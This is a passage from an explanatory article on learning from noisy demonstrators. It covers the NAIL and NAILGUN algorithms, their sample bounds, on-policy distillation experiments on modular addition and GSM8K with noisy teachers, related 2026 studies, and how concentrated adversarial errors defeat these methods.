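4. Multiply each candidate's weight by the H-th root of the probability that a noisy version of it would have given all these answers. Rescale the weights and return to step 2.
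5. After n rounds, pick one of the n averaged policies at random.

The loss for a candidate π is

−Σₕ log[(1 − η)·π(a′ₕ|sₕ) + η·ν(a′ₕ|sₕ)].

Adding the noise to the candidate lets the learner recover the clean expert. Under ordinary log loss, a driver who always turns left gives "right" zero probability, so one mistaken "right" would rule that driver out. The best fit would be a policy that turns left 90% of the time, which copies the demonstrator's errors. Under NAIL's loss, the driver who always turns left fits the same answers best.

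At the last junction, each "left" multiplies the odds in favour of the left-turning driver by 9^(1/100), or about 1.02. The odds typically reach 99 to 1 after about 260 episodes. The H-th root slows learning, but it is necessary in the proof to control the loss over a whole trajectory.

NAIL's expected distance from the clean expert is at most of order

H/(1 − η) · √(log|Π|/n),

so the number of episodes grows with H² instead of exponentially. For 1,000 deterministic candidates, H = 100, η = 0.2 and a distance of 0.1, and with unstated constants set to 1, this comes to about 11 million episodes. The bound for recordings gives about 760 billion at 95% confidence. At η = 0.05, however, NAIL's bound is nearly 8 million and the one for recordings about 19,000. NAIL's guarantee is therefore the better one only when the noise is heavy or the task is long. Some growth with H is unavoidable for experts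 who act at random, since Sriraman and colleagues construct a task in which every method needs at least order ηH/((1 − η)²g²) episodes to bring the shortfall in return below g.

### When the noise is unknown

NAIL requires known values of η and ν. Without them, the demonstrator's answers may not be enough to determine the expert's policy. If a demonstrator brakes 90% of the time, the expert may always intend to brake, with noise accounting for the other 10%, or may intend to brake only 90% of the time.

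A second algorithm, NAILGUN, avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the expert is deterministic. It also needs an upper limit α on the error rate and an upper limit ρ on the probability that the noise gives to any single action, with α(1 + ρ) < 1. The expert's action then has a probability of at least 1 − α and each wrong action has at most αρ, so the condition makes the expert's action more likely than any particular wrong one.

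The condition can hold even when the demonstrator gives the right answer less than half the time. With ten possible actions and noise spread evenly over them, ρ is 0.1 and the condition allows error rates α up to about 90%. At an error rate of 80%, the demonstrator gives the right answer 28% of the time and each wrong one 8% of the time. If the noise nearly always produces the same action, ρ is close to 1 and the limit on α falls to about 50%.

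NAILGUN multiplies a candidate's weight by √((1 − α)/(αρ)) for each answer that the candidate agrees with. When driving, it takes the action whose supporting candidates have the most total weight in each state. If that action is wrong, at least half the weight is on candidates that are wrong there, and the demonstrator's answers shrink their weight relative to the expert's by a constant factor on average. This limits the expected number of episodes containing any mistake, however long the task is. With 1,000 candidates, α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 41 episodes, and about 830 rounds guarantee an expected distance of 0.1. Both figures include the explicit constants, and neither depends on H.

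### Teaching language models with unreliable teachers

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model assesses each token in the context of the student's text. The method uses the student's text because, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, a student trained on the teacher's text learns only in contexts the teacher reaches, so the student's errors can compound. Sriraman and colleagues add, on theoretical grounds, that the teacher's own early mistakes can spoil the rest of its text.

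They compared behaviour cloning with two standard forms of on-policy distillation and two practical versions of NAIL. The forward forms train the student to predict tokens that the teacher samples. The reverse forms use the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student samples. In the NAIL versions, the student writes the context by always choosing its most probable token, whereas in standard distillation it samples each token. The NAIL versions train a single network by gradient descent and leave out the noise correction, so they test the choice of context more than the algorithm in the theorem.

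The first task was to add 31 numbers from 0 to 6, writing down the running total modulo 7 after each. The noisy teacher replaced each digit with a random one with probability 0.2. After its first wrong digit, all later digits were random. Only about 0.3% of its solutions were correct throughout.

With η = 0, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as the theory for clean experts predicts. With η = 0.2, both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and both standard forms of distillation had still not learned the task after 3 million examples. Asking the teacher was not enough by itself, because a student that samples its tokens makes random mistakes of its own, and this teacher gives useless answers after any mistake. This is also why forward distillation stayed near chance even with η = 0.

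The second task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million parameters and started at 9% accuracy. The clean expert was the teacher sampled at temperature 1, which had 60% accuracy. The noisy expert was the same teacher sampled at temperature 4, where improbable tokens are much more common, and it had 0% accuracy.

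With the clean teacher, all four online methods did much better than cloning, and the two forward versions reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard distillation ended at 0%, but reverse NAIL rose above the student's starting accuracy. Sriraman and colleagues say in their main text that only reverse NAIL made progress, but they say in an appendix that both versions of NAIL did.

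A student can learn from a high-temperature teacher that never gets a problem right, because raising the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities but keeps their order. The best next token is still the most probable one, which would not be so if the teacher were wrong about the mathematics. This test illustrates the principle but doesn't solve a practical problem, because an engineer with access to the teacher's full probabilities could turn the temperature back down.

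#### Other explanations for the gains

Noise doesn't easily explain why online methods also did better with the clean teacher. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) identifies another cause, a student that cannot represent the teacher's policy. This is plausible for a student about a quarter of the teacher's size, and Sriraman and colleagues also consider it likely. But their theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the clean expert is among the candidates.

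Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, show how common online objectives can fail. In their example, a bad student policy often visits a state that a nearly optimal policy would handle badly but almost never reaches. The objectives evaluate both policies on the bad one's trajectories, so the learner can keep the bad policy indefinitely. To fix this, Liu et al. give less weight to states that the policy under evaluation would rarely visit. They also prove that when the goal is to match the teacher, text written by the teacher can be as useful as text written by the student. If the learner sees only the teacher's probability for the observed token, student-written text can require far more data. The exponential advantage of asking the teacher therefore depends on trying to match a clean expert behind a noisy teacher.

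Some of the benefit of distillation may not come from the teacher. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and checked the teacher's signals on the student's final answers. With the smallest teacher, 31% of these signals were wrong, either penalising a correct answer or rewarding an incorrect one. With the largest, 51% were wrong, because that teacher penalised nearly everything the student wrote. Yet the student improved about equally whether it trained on all the responses, only those with wrong signals, or only those without.

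Without a teacher, a fixed penalty on the 20% of tokens that the student had found least likely worked as well as distillation. Making the penalty larger where the student was more uncertain raised accuracy on a set of competition problems to 50%, compared with 35% for distillation. Ding and Zhang could check only the final answers, so the teacher's signals on the reasoning steps may have been better. Still, a student can improve under a noisy teacher without learning from it. Sriraman and colleagues' tests on grade-school problems had no teacher-free comparison.

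### Errors that are not random

Asking again helps because each answer brings fresh, independent noise. It doesn't help against consistent mistakes, such as always braking too late.

An adversary could do more harm with fewer errors. With the demonstrator that has ten possible actions and an error rate of 0.8, an adversary could put all the errors on one wrong action. That action would get 80% of the answers and the right one 20%, so NAILGUN would learn the wrong action. NAIL can in principle handle noise concentrated on one action, but only if the learner knows which action it is in each state, which an adversary would not reveal.

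An adversary can also concentrate errors on one state. A demonstrator who answers 99 of 100 questions correctly but always says "accelerate" at a wet red light has an average error rate of 1%. The theorems require the error rate to stay within the limit in every state, and at the wet red light it is 100%. The learner would need a second source of answers for that state, such as another demonstrator whose errors are unrelated to the first one's.
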